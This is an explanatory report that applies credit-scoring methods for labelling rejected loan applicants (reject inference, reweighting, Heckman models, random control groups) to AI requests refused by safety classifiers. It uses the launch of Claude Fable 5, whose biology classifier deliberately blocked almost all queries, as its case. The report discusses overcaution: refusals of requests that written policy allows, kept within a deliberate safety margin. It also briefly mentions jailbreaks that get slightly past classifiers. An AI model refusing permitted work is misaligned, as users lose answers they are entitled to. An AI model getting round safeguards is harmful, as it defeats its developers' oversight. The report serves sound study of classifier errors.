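# Randomised control groups from credit scoring as a way to label refused AI requests

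## Why the outcomes of rejected cases are missing

A lender that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. It learns this only about the people it accepts, and it uses their behaviour to build the rule for accepting future applicants. An AI developer that refuses some requests to its model is in a similar position. It can read a refused request, but it has no answer to inspect and no later use of that answer to follow, so it has little evidence for judging whether the refusal was necessary. Credit scoring, the statistical prediction of who will repay, has a long literature on this gap. One remedy from this literature is to accept a small random share of the applicants the lender would otherwise reject.

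### What a lender's records contain

The lender's main tool is the scorecard, a statistical model that estimates an applicant's probability of default from what the lender knows about them (income, past loans, missed payments). The lender sets a threshold and accepts everyone whose estimate is at or below it. Over time, it learns which borrowers repaid and which defaulted, called good and bad risks in the industry. A group's bad rate is the share of bad risks in it. Applicants above the threshold get no loan, so they are never counted as good or bad risks.

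Rejected cases can be the great majority. In 2012 the American online lender LendingClub received 390,644 applications and issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, according to figures in *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026). The bad rate among borrowers was about 16%. The repayment data contain nothing about the other 337,277 applicants. The bad rate among everyone who applied would have been 2% if all of them would have repaid, and 89% if none would have. Neither extreme is believable, but excluding them requires an assumption about the rejected applicants. The range is narrower for a German bank described in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026). The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults, so the bad rate for the whole pool could be anywhere from 2% to 61%.

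Data of this sort have selective labels, meaning that the outcome (the label) is recorded only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues on bail, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail cannot find out what the defendant would have done if released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain how this affects a model. The developer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome Y given the recorded features X, but training on the available data yields P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same probability among the cases that a decision-maker let through.

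Some missing labels can be recovered. Mansouri's example is a hospital that lacks the later history of patients who went elsewhere for care; the history exists, and linking the two sets of records recovers it. A rejected applicant's repayment can't be recovered from any records, because there was no loan to repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) draws this distinction between labels that exist for everyone but stay hidden and labels that are created only on acceptance.

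### Missing at random and missing not at random

Which corrections can work depends on why the outcomes are missing. Write a = 1 if the lender accepted an applicant and y for how the loan would have turned out. The outcomes are missing at random if

P(a = 1 | X, y) = P(a = 1 | X),

that is, if the recorded features account for the lender's decision so fully that knowing the outcome as well would not help anyone guess it. The name misleads, since no chance need enter into it. A lender that always follows the same scorecard meets the condition exactly, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out.

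When the equation fails, the outcomes are missing not at random. Suppose a loan officer notices that an applicant has a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt, and rejects the application although the score was fine. If the data does not include the judgment, two applicants who look identical on file can get different decisions for a reason related to repayment. The accepted one is then the safer of the two. Bücker expresses this with a formula in which the log-odds of seeing the outcome are γ₀ + γ_X·x + γ_Y·y. If γ_Y is zero, the outcomes are missing at random, and the further it is from zero, the greater the departure from that. The lender sees the outcome y only for accepted applicants, so it cannot estimate γ_Y just by fitting the formula to its records.

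When outcomes are missing at random, Kozodoi and colleagues note, a model such as logistic regression needs no correction in training. A strict threshold still causes a problem, because cases above it have no chance of acceptance. The usual statistical corrections assume that every case had some chance of receiving a label, and De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels. In New Hampshire, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges release no such defendants, a model trained on released defendants has no data about them and can only extrapolate from other people. Lending simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues produced a similar gap. The accepted sample contained nobody in the range where one feature's values were most common among applicants.

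### Why a test on accepted cases flatters the model

The missing outcomes affect testing as well as training, because the lender usually tests a scorecard on past borrowers too. The invented figures below show the effect for a lender that has 1,000 applicants and accepts anyone whose estimated chance of default is 10% or less.

| Estimated chance of default | Applicants | Decision | Defaults predicted | Defaults if all got loans | Defaults the lender sees |
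|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | Accept | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 200 | Accept | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| 20% | 200 | Reject | 40 | 80 | No record |
| 30% | 200 | Reject | 60 | 120 | No record |

The scorecard predicts 40 defaults among the 600 accepted applicants and the lender counts 44, so the scorecard appears accurate. Across all 1,000 applicants, it predicts 140 defaults, but 244 would occur if the lender accepted everyone. Data on more borrowers like those already accepted would not reveal the error, because it lies entirely in the two rows without records. The lender discovers it only when it changes its policy. If the lender relies on the good test result and raises the threshold to 20%, it budgets for 40 extra defaults but gets 80.

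Kozodoi and colleagues measured how large the error can become. In their simulation, a lender scored 500 successive batches of applicants and retrained its scorecard each time on everyone it had accepted so far. Among the applicants the scorecard ranked safest, the bad rate was about 1.4% when measured on past accepted applicants and about 21% when measured on a sample of the whole applicant population. The error did not depend on the kind of missingness. When a hidden feature overruled the scorecard in a growing share of cases, so that outcomes were missing not at random, the test on accepted applicants was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

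A simulation can exaggerate, but the same paper also includes figures from a real lender, Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and counted a customer as bad after three months in arrears. Of its accepted applicants, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the 1,967 applicants it had approved at random. The difference shows how unrepresentative the accepted group was of the whole pool, though it doesn't measure the scorecard's accuracy.

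The bias can make a model look worse as well as better, so *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) says only that accuracy on observed outcomes "may misrepresent true performance". It can even rank two models in the wrong order. In a toy case from Mansouri, outcomes are recorded for a quarter of a population, and half of those outcomes are zeros and half are ones. One model always predicts zero and the other always predicts one, so they are equally accurate on the recorded outcomes. If every unseen outcome is a zero, the first model is wrong for an eighth of the population and the second for seven eighths. If every unseen outcome is a one, the error rates are reversed. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to the fact that the data for judging a new system come from the same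 decision system that one hopes to improve.

### Safety classifiers and the launch of Fable 5

An AI developer's equivalent of the scorecard is the safety classifier, an automated system that blocks requests or answers it judges potentially harmful. A false positive is a refused request that the developer's written policy would allow, like a good loan applicant turned away. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through, like a bad applicant accepted. The lender's records show only the second kind of mistake, as a default. A developer may not learn of even that kind, because nobody might report what came of a harmful answer.

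Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example of such a system. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted and is available to a small group of trusted partners. Fable's classifiers are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which is the attempt to train a rival model on Fable's answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also lists work that would speed up frontier AI development as a target.

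A refused request often still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. In Anthropic's apps, a request flagged by a classifier went to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, and the user saw a notice about the switch. Developers who used Fable through the API got a block with a reason by default, but could opt in to the same fallback. This report counts both as refused requests. It does not count cases where the model itself declines without a classifier, which *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) also treats separately. The fallback is like a lender offering a smaller loan than the customer asked for. Whether the customer repays it is weak evidence of whether they would have repaid the larger one.

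Anthropic set Fable 5's biology classifier very wide. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". The launch announcement says "most requests" and the guide by Bricken and colleagues says "every topic", but all three describe the broad blocking as intentional. The company judged that Fable could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that such help is hard to tell from ordinary science. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Waiting for the research needed to build a narrower classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

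Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide to a biologist's experience, since nearly every working question would have run into the classifier. The company expected complaints, and its representative Dianne Penn conceded at the launch, in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), that some benign requests might be blocked at first.

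### Refusals that are not labelling errors

Some of those blocks were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company makes its cybersecurity classifiers trigger on requests it knows are likely benign. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wide margin catches more of the harmful requests that look innocent. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past the safeguards, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier only reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. The biology classifier also had a margin, containing content that Anthropic describes as "very likely benign". Anthropic narrowed that margin by retraining the classifier in August 2026, but *Claude Fable 5.2*, its page for the model's November successor, still lists biology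 and cybersecurity as areas where many flagged queries go to less capable models.

A refused request may therefore be a false positive even if nobody mislabelled it. Take a student who asked Fable in June how a common vaccine works and got an answer from Opus instead. The written policy allows the question, and the developer would have said so if asked, so another "benign" label would give it no new information. Lenders also knowingly reject applicants who will probably repay. In the invented table, the scorecard predicts that four in five applicants in the 20% row will repay, but the lender still rejects them because a default costs more than a repaid loan earns. A single repayment from that row would not show that the prediction or the rejection was wrong.

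Labels could still help the developer estimate what share of requests in the margin are harmful. "Very likely benign" describes these requests as a group, and the margin exists because of the exceptions. How wide it is should depend on whether one request in a hundred is harmful or one in a hundred thousand, and a developer can be wrong about that rate.

Both kinds of missing data also occur with refused AI requests. If a classifier decides alone and the developer keeps everything the classifier read, the outcomes are missing at random, as with a lender who never overrules the scorecard. But Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users that the checks also cover memory, files and web search results, so text they never typed can trigger a block. An analyst who had only the typed messages could therefore lack information that led to the block, the equivalent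 of the court judgment. Even with complete records, the developer has no answered requests from beyond the classifier's boundary to learn from, because Fable never answers them.

Accepting a random share of the cases that would normally be rejected would provide some of the missing outcomes. Lenders call these randomly accepted cases the control group. Medical researchers would call them the treated group, because they receive something (a loan or an answer), and would use "control" for those who go without. The question is whether an AI developer could learn about its refused requests as a lender learns about its rejected applicants, by letting a small random share of them through, and for which requests the knowledge would be worth the risk.

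## Estimating rejected applicants' outcomes without lending to them

A control group costs money because the lender makes loans that its own scorecard predicts will go bad. Reject inference is a cheaper method that estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid, using information the lender already has or can buy. The lender often keeps rejected applicants' application forms, so it knows their income and past arrears and lacks only the outcome. The purpose is to improve the scorecard, because, as *Reject inference methods in credit scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) points out, a lender learns its score from one population and uses it on another.

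### Filling in the missing labels

The table uses ten invented applicants to show how the simplest methods work. The lender has sorted them into two risk bands and accepted six. One of the six defaulted, so the observed bad rate is 17%. The last column is for reweighting, which is explained after the labelling methods.

| Applicant | Risk band | Decision | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
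| 1 | Low | Accepted | Repaid | 1.25 |
| 2 | Low | Accepted | Repaid | 1.25 |
| 3 | Low | Accepted | Repaid | 1.25 |
| 4 | Low | Accepted | Repaid | 1.25 |
| 5 | Low | Rejected | Unknown | None |
| 6 | High | Accepted | Repaid | 2.5 |
| 7 | High | Accepted | Defaulted | 2.5 |
| 8 | High | Rejected | Unknown | None |
| 9 | High | Rejected | Unknown | None |
| 10 | High | Rejected | Unknown | None |

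The crudest method labels every rejected applicant bad. The lender then counts five bad cases in ten, a bad rate of 50%, and trains its new scorecard on all ten. This assumes that the old scorecard never rejected anyone who would have repaid. Each such applicant gets a false label, and the more false labels there are, the more closely the new scorecard reproduces the old one's refusals.

In the hard cutoff method, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to estimate each rejected applicant's chance of default, and labels everyone above a threshold as bad and the rest as good. A model trained on the six accepted rows would estimate 0% for the low band and 50% for the high band. With a threshold of 30%, applicant 5 becomes good and applicants 8, 9 and 10 become bad, so the bad rate is 40%. With a threshold of 60%, all four become good and the bad rate is 10%. The method assumes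 that the pattern among accepted applicants also holds for rejected ones. That assumption can hold when outcomes are missing at random, but it fails when the lender rejected people for reasons not recorded in the model's data. The threshold adds further error because it treats an applicant with a 50% chance of default as certain to default or certain to repay.

Parceling avoids that by drawing the labels at random within each band. If half the accepted applicants in the high band default, the lender labels each rejected applicant there bad with a probability of 50%. On average, this gives 1.5 more bad cases and a bad rate of 25%. A lender that thinks its rejected applicants were riskier can raise the probability. Raising it to 75%, for example, gives an average bad rate of 32.5%. As Kozodoi and colleagues note, parceling can therefore work even when outcomes are missing not at random, provided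 the lender picks the right increase, which it can't determine from its records.

Self-learning labels rejected applicants in rounds. The lender trains a model on accepted applicants, scores the rejected ones, and labels only those with the most confident predictions. It adds them to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process until no confident predictions are left. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, notes that this method assumes labelled and unlabelled cases follow the same distribution. In lending they do not, because the scorecard separated them by their features. A confident mistake in the first round becomes training data in the second and can produce more mistakes of the same kind. The same can happen with safety classifiers trained on machine-written labels.

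### Reweighting the accepted applicants

Reweighting, which lenders also call augmentation, leaves the rejected applicants unlabelled and makes some of the accepted ones count for more. Crook and Banasik, in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, describe the steps. The lender first fits a model that predicts who gets accepted. It sorts all applicants into bands by that prediction and counts the accepted applicants A and the rejected applicants R in each band. Every accepted applicant in the band then gets the weight

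(A + R) / A,

and the lender trains the new scorecard on the weighted accepted cases. The weight is one divided by the band's acceptance rate, so it is an inverse-probability weight whose probability the lender has had to estimate.

In the table, the low band has four accepted applicants out of five, so each gets a weight of 5/4 = 1.25. The high band has two out of five, so each gets 5/2 = 2.5. The six weights add up to ten, the total number of applicants. Applicant 7's default now counts as 2.5 defaults, so the estimated bad rate rises from 17% to 25%.

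The calculation assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants in the same band. Suppose instead that a loan officer rejected applicants 8, 9 and 10 because each had a court judgment that isn't in the data, and that all three would have defaulted. If applicant 5 would have repaid, the true bad rate is 40%, and reweighting has corrected about a third of the error.

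Reweighting can also fail because too few accepted applicants resemble the rejected ones. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) gives an example with 1,289 accepted and 5,157 rejected applicants. In the band with the lowest predicted chance of acceptance, 37 accepted applicants represented 4,641 people, about 125 each. Six of the 37 (16%) were bad, compared with 39% of all the rejected applicants in the sample. The German bank in Bücker's data accepted 63% of its existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, and the largest weight was 307. The weighted sample had an effective size of about 342 cases, from 9,780 applications. If a lender follows its scorecard without exception, every accepted applicant had an acceptance probability of one, so none of them can represent a rejected applicant.

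### Why the accepted cases cannot settle the matter

The ten rows have now yielded bad rates of 10%, 25%, 32.5%, 40% and 50%, and nothing in the table favours one over another. The reason lies in how the bad rate among applicants with recorded features X breaks down. With a = 1 for accepted, a = 0 for rejected and y = 1 for default,

P(y = 1 | X) = P(y = 1 | X, a = 1) · P(a = 1 | X) + P(y = 1 | X, a = 0) · P(a = 0 | X).

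The lender can estimate three of the four terms on the right. The fourth, P(y = 1 | X, a = 0), is the default rate among rejected applicants, and the lender's records contain no information about it.

Suppose a lender accepts 60 of 100 applicants with identical files, and 6 of the 60 default. If the lender chose the 60 for reasons unrelated to repayment, about 4 of the 40 rejected applicants would also have defaulted, and the default rate for all 100 would be about 10%. If it rejected the 40 because an officer noticed something worrying that the file omits, perhaps 20 of them would have defaulted, and the rate would be 26%. The lender's records are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those records gives the same estimate for both and must be wrong in at least one. More data of the same kind or a better algorithm would not help.

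*Can reject inference ever work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) made the classic case for doubting reject inference. As Crook and Banasik explain the argument, the problem can arise even when no loan officer is involved, if the old scorecard used a feature that the new one lacks. Suppose the old scorecard counted court judgments and the lender can no longer obtain them. Accepted and rejected applicants who look alike on the new scorecard then differ in a way that bears on repayment. For the same reason, *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) lists access to the features behind the current scorecard as the first requirement for correcting the bias.

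If the new scorecard includes everything that influenced the old decisions, outcomes are missing at random and a well-specified model doesn't need reject inference. If the scorecard leaves something out, reject inference rests on a false assumption. Banasik and Crook describe a case in between. A lender might fit a straight line to a relationship that curves among riskier applicants, and giving extra weight to the riskiest accepted applicants can then improve the fit where the decisions are hardest. This corrects the shape of the model but adds no information about unrecorded features.

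### Modelling the decision or buying outside data

The Heckman selection model tries to overcome this problem by modelling acceptance and repayment together. One equation estimates how likely an applicant is to be accepted and another how likely they are to default, each with an error term for whatever the recorded features leave out. When an applicant is accepted despite a file that made acceptance unlikely, something unrecorded must have counted in their favour. If such applicants also default less often than their files predict, the two error terms are correlated, and the model uses that correlation to estimate how much worse the rejected applicants would have done.

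The Heckman model assumes that the errors in its acceptance and repayment equations follow a normal distribution. It also relies on a feature that affects acceptance but not repayment, which is hard to find when a lender accepts people according to how likely they are to repay. The model corrects for selection using the correlation between the two equations' errors, but if people never override the scorecard, the acceptance equation has no error. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, the model did poorly when outcomes were missing at random. It beat their own method only when people overrode the scorecard in more than about a fifth of cases.

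Bücker examines another method, which uses a "shadow variable" that predicts repayment but has no direct influence on acceptance. Suppose that people who have lived longer at one address repay more often, and that the lender ignores time at address when deciding whom to accept. If rejected applicants have still moved more recently than accepted ones with similar files, the lender must have been selecting on something else related to repayment, and the size of the difference shows how strongly. A 2013 study of the German bank, co-authored by Bücker, used months at the current address as its shadow variable. It estimated that a good risk had 939 times the odds of acceptance of a bad risk with the same recorded features. But the variable hardly predicted repayment, and Bücker's reanalysis gives a range from 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

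A usable shadow variable is hard to find because a scorecard is built to use whatever predicts default. The features it uses influence acceptance, and those it ignores usually do little to predict repayment. Bücker found no usable shadow variable among the bank's 13 features, or among six features in a set of 1.8 million LendingClub applications.

A lender can also assume a limit on how much acceptance depended on information missing from the file, then check which conclusions still hold. For the bank's existing customers, Bücker allowed a good applicant to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad applicant with the same file. Nine of the scorecard's coefficients were statistically significant when estimated from accepted applicants alone. Under this assumption, only one of the nine, for the lowest credit-bureau class, still had a clear sign at 95% confidence.

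Unlike the other methods, buying credit bureau data gives the lender new information. Some of the applicants it rejects borrow elsewhere, and a bureau records how they repaid. The lender treats that record as if it were the outcome of the loan it refused. Crook and Banasik cite a test on business leases in which this brought the predicted share of bad cases considerably closer to the true share. The method assumes that someone who repays one lender would have repaid the other, though the amount and the interest rate may have been quite different. It also leaves out applicants whom every lender rejected, who are probably the riskiest. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* adds that buying the data can be unrealistic for some institutions.

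Bureau records have also shown how unreliable purely internal methods can be. Gayler (2017), in *A case study of reject inference*, compared a lender's scores with bureau outcomes for both accepted and rejected applicants. The relationship between score and outcome differed strongly between the two groups, so extrapolating from the accepted applicants was likely to give quite wrong results. Gayler also notes that internal methods should not work in principle, because they add no information, but practitioners generally believe they work well enough.

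### Tests on a lender that accepted almost everyone

Testing whether these methods work well enough requires data in which the rejected applicants' outcomes are known, and such data are rare. Crook and Banasik obtained some from a British lender that accepted virtually everyone who applied for one product during a period in 1997 and recorded which applicants it would normally have rejected. About 35% of the 12,208 applicants in the sample were classed as bad, meaning that their accounts went to debt recovery within a year.

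They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the scorecard gives a randomly chosen bad applicant a higher estimate of risk than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC measures only the ordering of applicants, so a scorecard can have a high AUC and still underestimate everyone's chance of default.

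The lender's normal rule, which would have accepted about two thirds of the applicants, left almost nothing to correct. A scorecard trained only on the applicants it would have accepted had an AUC of 0.782 on the whole pool, against 0.784 for one trained on everybody. Reweighting lowered the first figure to 0.777. The normal rule would have accepted many bad risks, so the first scorecard's training data included plenty of them.

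Crook and Banasik therefore built a stricter rule. They fitted an acceptance model to the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to sort the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants into five equal bands, with bad rates ranging from 11% in the safest band to 55% in the riskiest. Then they pretended that the lender had accepted only the safest band. A scorecard trained on that band had an AUC of 0.865 when tested on other applicants from the same band and 0.782 on the whole pool. Reweighting was meant to improve the scorecard, but it lowered the second figure to 0.737.

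The scorecard trained on the safest band classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for one trained on everybody. When Crook and Banasik kept the first scorecard and only moved its threshold to match the true bad rate of the whole pool, the figure rose to 72.6%. Knowing that rate was therefore enough to achieve about two thirds of the possible gain. Hard cutoff might have supplied the rate, but Crook and Banasik called the method "useless and harmless" and found that it estimated the rate too poorly to help.

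Banasik and Crook later ran a Heckman-type model on the same data, and the correction left the AUC unchanged at 0.784. The estimated correlation between the two error terms was not significant. Combining the model with reweighting lowered the AUC to 0.750. They caution that these results come from one data set, and that reject inference might do better where acceptance decisions use a lot of information that the new scorecard lacks.

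### The Monedo comparison

Kozodoi and colleagues repeated the test on modern data, with more methods and far more features. They used data from the lender Monedo on micro-loans to customers in Spain, with 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 rejected ones, each with 2,409 features. The holdout was the 1,967 applications that Monedo approved at random. Its bad rate was 66%, compared with 39% among the accepted applications.

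Those figures also show that the files are not a representative cross-section of Monedo's applicants. If Monedo had accepted and rejected applicants in the same proportions as in the data set, about 125% of the rejected applicants would have to be bad to bring the overall bad rate to 66%. The paper gives Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20% to 40%. At those rates, and if the other figures are representative, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would be bad.

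The researchers corrected the training data with each method in turn, trained a scorecard and tested it on the holdout. They measured its AUC and the bad rate among the applicants it would accept if it took the safest 20% to 40%. The last column shows each method's average rank across four measures of accuracy, so lower is better.

| Method | AUC | Bad rate among those accepted | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
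| Kozodoi and colleagues' self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% | 1.72 |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% | 3.83 |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% | 3.91 |
| Heckman model, two-step | 0.803 | 23.8% | 4.03 |
| Ignoring rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% | 4.12 |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% | 4.84 |
| Labels from bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% | 5.69 |
| Heckman-type model, bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% | 8.53 |
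| Autoencoder | 0.730 | 30.6% | 8.77 |
| Labelling all rejected applicants bad | 0.668 | 31.4% | 9.56 |

Five of the nine corrections ranked below making no correction. Labelling every rejected applicant bad came last, as expected if a sixth to a quarter of them would have repaid. The autoencoder, a neural network that recodes the features so that accepted applicants look more like the whole pool, performed poorly with 2,409 features. The bureau result is a weaker test of outside data than it may seem, because the labels came from bureau scores, which are predictions, rather than from records of how people had repaid other loans.

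The best-performing method is a more cautious form of self-learning. It first sets aside the rejected applicants least like the accepted ones, because a model trained on accepted applicants is unreliable for them. It also sets aside those most like the accepted ones, because they would add little. A simple logistic regression then labels some of the rest, with more bad cases than good ones among those labelled, and a stronger model is trained on the result. By design, the procedure leaves most of the bias in place. Kozodoi and colleagues found that labelling a small, well-chosen set of rejected applicants produced a better scorecard than trying to label them all.

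An increase in AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 is useful to a business that makes many loans, but it is small compared with the loss from bias that the method is meant to correct. In the paper's simulation, where the researchers knew every outcome, the method recovered about a quarter of that loss, and it helped only when the lender accepted fewer than about 20% of applicants. Four middling methods beat 0.798 by about half a point. All the trials behind these figures reuse the same 1,967 borrowers, so a difference that small might not hold for another lender.

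Kozodoi and colleagues found that correcting how a scorecard is tested helped more than correcting how it is trained. When they estimated a scorecard's AUC from accepted applicants alone, the root mean square error was 0.123. Their Bayesian evaluation includes rejected applicants in the test. It takes each rejected applicant's estimated chance of default from an earlier scorecard, uses that chance to draw a random good or bad label, and calculates the AUC on everyone. It repeats this many times and averages the results. This reduced the error to 0.011, while reweighting the accepted test cases gave an error of 0.128. With assumed loan sizes and interest rates, the Bayesian evaluation raised the return on each dollar lent by up to 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the better training method.

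Without the random holdout, the lender couldn't have known that the Bayesian estimate was good. The method takes its guesses from a scorecard trained on accepted applicants. In the simulation those guesses were worse, and the error in the estimated bad rate fell only from 20 percentage points to 9. A lender with no random sample couldn't tell which of these two situations it was in. It also couldn't choose a method by testing on accepted applicants. In the group's 2019 paper, the researchers ranked a set of scoring models by their AUC on accepted applicants and again by their AUC on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so the first was practically useless for predicting the second.

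Specialists still disagree about how much reject inference helps. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls its practical benefit questionable and advises care. A conference abstract titled *Reject Inference* reports that some in the field attribute any gain to chance, while others see moderate improvements. It also suggests that these methods may amplify unfairness if the old scorecard rejected a protected group too often and the new one learns from labels based on those rejections.

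### When decision-makers differ

Differences in leniency between loan officers can provide information about rejected applicants without an experiment or credit bureau data. When officers decide on similar cases, a lenient officer's loans show what happened to applicants whom a strict officer would have rejected. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) works out what can be learned this way.

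Suppose two loan officers each receive 100 randomly assigned applicants with the same recorded features. The strict officer accepts 60 and sees 6 defaults. Her 40 rejected applicants might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the true default rate for all 100 lies between 6% and 46%. The lenient officer accepts 80 and sees 16 defaults, which puts the rate between 16% and 36%. Because random assignment made the two groups alike, both ranges must hold, and the lenient officer's is narrower. If he also accepts everyone she would have accepted, his 20 additional loans account for the 10 additional defaults, so half of the applicants on whom the two officers disagree would default.

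This works only if the officers differ in how readily they accept similar applicants. The assignment must also be unrelated to any unrecorded feature that bears on repayment. That condition fails if the manager sends difficult cases to the most experienced officer. The assignment must not affect repayment either, as it would if one officer also offered lower interest rates. Economists call a variable that meets such conditions an instrument. Chen and colleagues also assume that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance.

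Even then the result is generally a range. To get a single figure, Chen and colleagues also assume, roughly, that the unrecorded features that make an applicant riskier are unrelated to those that make the officers disagree about that applicant. The bad rate is then the difference in defaults divided by the difference in acceptances. For the two officers that is (16 − 6) / (80 − 60), or 50%. But the true rate cannot exceed 36%, so the assumption must be false in this example. The disputed applicants are riskier than average, as one would expect. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many practical settings.

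They tested both versions on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned the applications to them at random, and hid the outcomes of applicants the officers rejected. The method based on ranges classified applicants more accurately than a model trained on the accepted cases alone, and its advantage grew as hidden features had more influence on the decisions. It did better than the single-figure method even in the simulation designed to satisfy the extra assumption, perhaps because dividing one small estimated difference by another is unstable. Ordinary reweighting did about as well as no correction. The simulation guaranteed random assignment, but a real lender would have to show that its own assignment was as good as random.

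Comparing officers also provides no information about applicants whom they all reject. The outcomes of the 20 applicants the lenient officer turned down are still unknown, and this accounts for the whole width of the remaining range.

An AI developer has fewer such differences to exploit, because a classifier applies the same threshold to everyone. A retrained classifier is somewhat like a second decision-maker. After Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology margin in August 2026, the model could answer some kinds of questions it had refused in June. But which version handled a question depended on the date, and the people who asked about biology in September may not resemble those who asked in June, some of whom had perhaps given up or gone elsewhere. To make the two groups comparable, the developer would have to assign each request at random to the stricter or the looser version, so that chance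 determined which requests between the two thresholds got an answer.

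## Randomly accepting a share of the rejected

A lender can randomise in this way without a second scorecard. It randomly selects a control group from the applicants it rejects, lends to them on its ordinary terms and records how many default.

### Drawing, recording and weighting

The lender first sets an acceptance probability, say 10%, for applicants its scorecard rejects. Each time the scorecard rejects someone, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.10, the applicant gets the loan. Otherwise the rejection stands. The lender records the score, the scorecard's decision, the final decision and the acceptance probability that applied that day. It then waits long enough to see which loans go bad.

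With an acceptance probability of 10%, each borrower in the control group represents 1 / 0.10 = 10 rejected applicants, so the inverse-probability weight is 10. The invented lender's scorecard rejected 400 of its 1,000 applicants and predicted that 100 of those 400 would default, when in fact 200 would. The lender makes about 40 of these loans and sees about 20 defaults. Multiplying by ten gives 200, and adding the 44 defaults among the applicants it accepted normally gives 244, the true figure for the whole pool.

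A real draw would rarely produce exactly 20 defaults, so the estimate has a standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error. For a rate r measured on n randomly drawn cases, the standard error is

√( r(1 − r) / n ).

With r = 0.5 and n = 40, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points, or about 32 defaults among the 400 rejected applicants. The scorecard's prediction of 100 defaults is about three standard errors below the estimate of 200. About 20 bad loans would therefore be enough to show that the scorecard badly underestimates these applicants' risk, but the size of the error would be known only roughly.

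The method works because the lender controls the random selection. A loan officer's private knowledge of a court judgment cannot affect who is selected, so the outcomes are missing at random by design. The control group can include any applicant whose acceptance probability is above zero. The lender also knows these probabilities because it set them, while a lender that reweights old records has to estimate them.

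The argument can be written in one line. Let pᵢ be the acceptance probability of applicant i, let aᵢ be 1 if that applicant gets a loan and 0 if not, and let yᵢ be 1 if the applicant would default. The estimated number of defaults is the sum of

aᵢ · yᵢ / pᵢ

over all applicants. Since aᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ, the ratio aᵢ / pᵢ is 1 on average, and the sum is correct on average however bad the scorecard is. This requires that every pᵢ be above zero and that the draw take no account of yᵢ.

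The lender uses the same weights to test and retrain its scorecards. In a test, each member of the control group counts ten times and each normally accepted borrower counts once, so the weighted sample resembles the whole pool of applicants. In retraining, a mistake on a member of the control group counts ten times as much as a mistake on a normally accepted borrower.

### Proposals and practice in lending

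David Hand and William Henley's 1993 paper is the classic criticism of reject inference. *Solving sample selection bias in credit scoring* attributes to it the view that the only robust approach is to accept a sample of rejected applications and observe their outcomes. Henley developed the idea in a doctoral thesis supervised by Hand, *Statistical aspects of credit scoring* (1995), using data from a large mail-order company that included the true outcomes of applicants whom the scorecard would have rejected. Henley called a sample with known outcomes on both sides of the threshold a calibration sample, and used it to correct estimates that would otherwise be based only on accepted customers.

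One of Henley's comparisons suggests that a calibration sample helps. Henley built one scorecard by extrapolating from accepted customers and another using a calibration sample, then used each to accept 70% of 4,305 other applicants. Both gave the same decision for most of them. Among applicants accepted only under the extrapolating scorecard, 68% were bad, compared with 59% of those accepted only under the calibrated one. The difference was just significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

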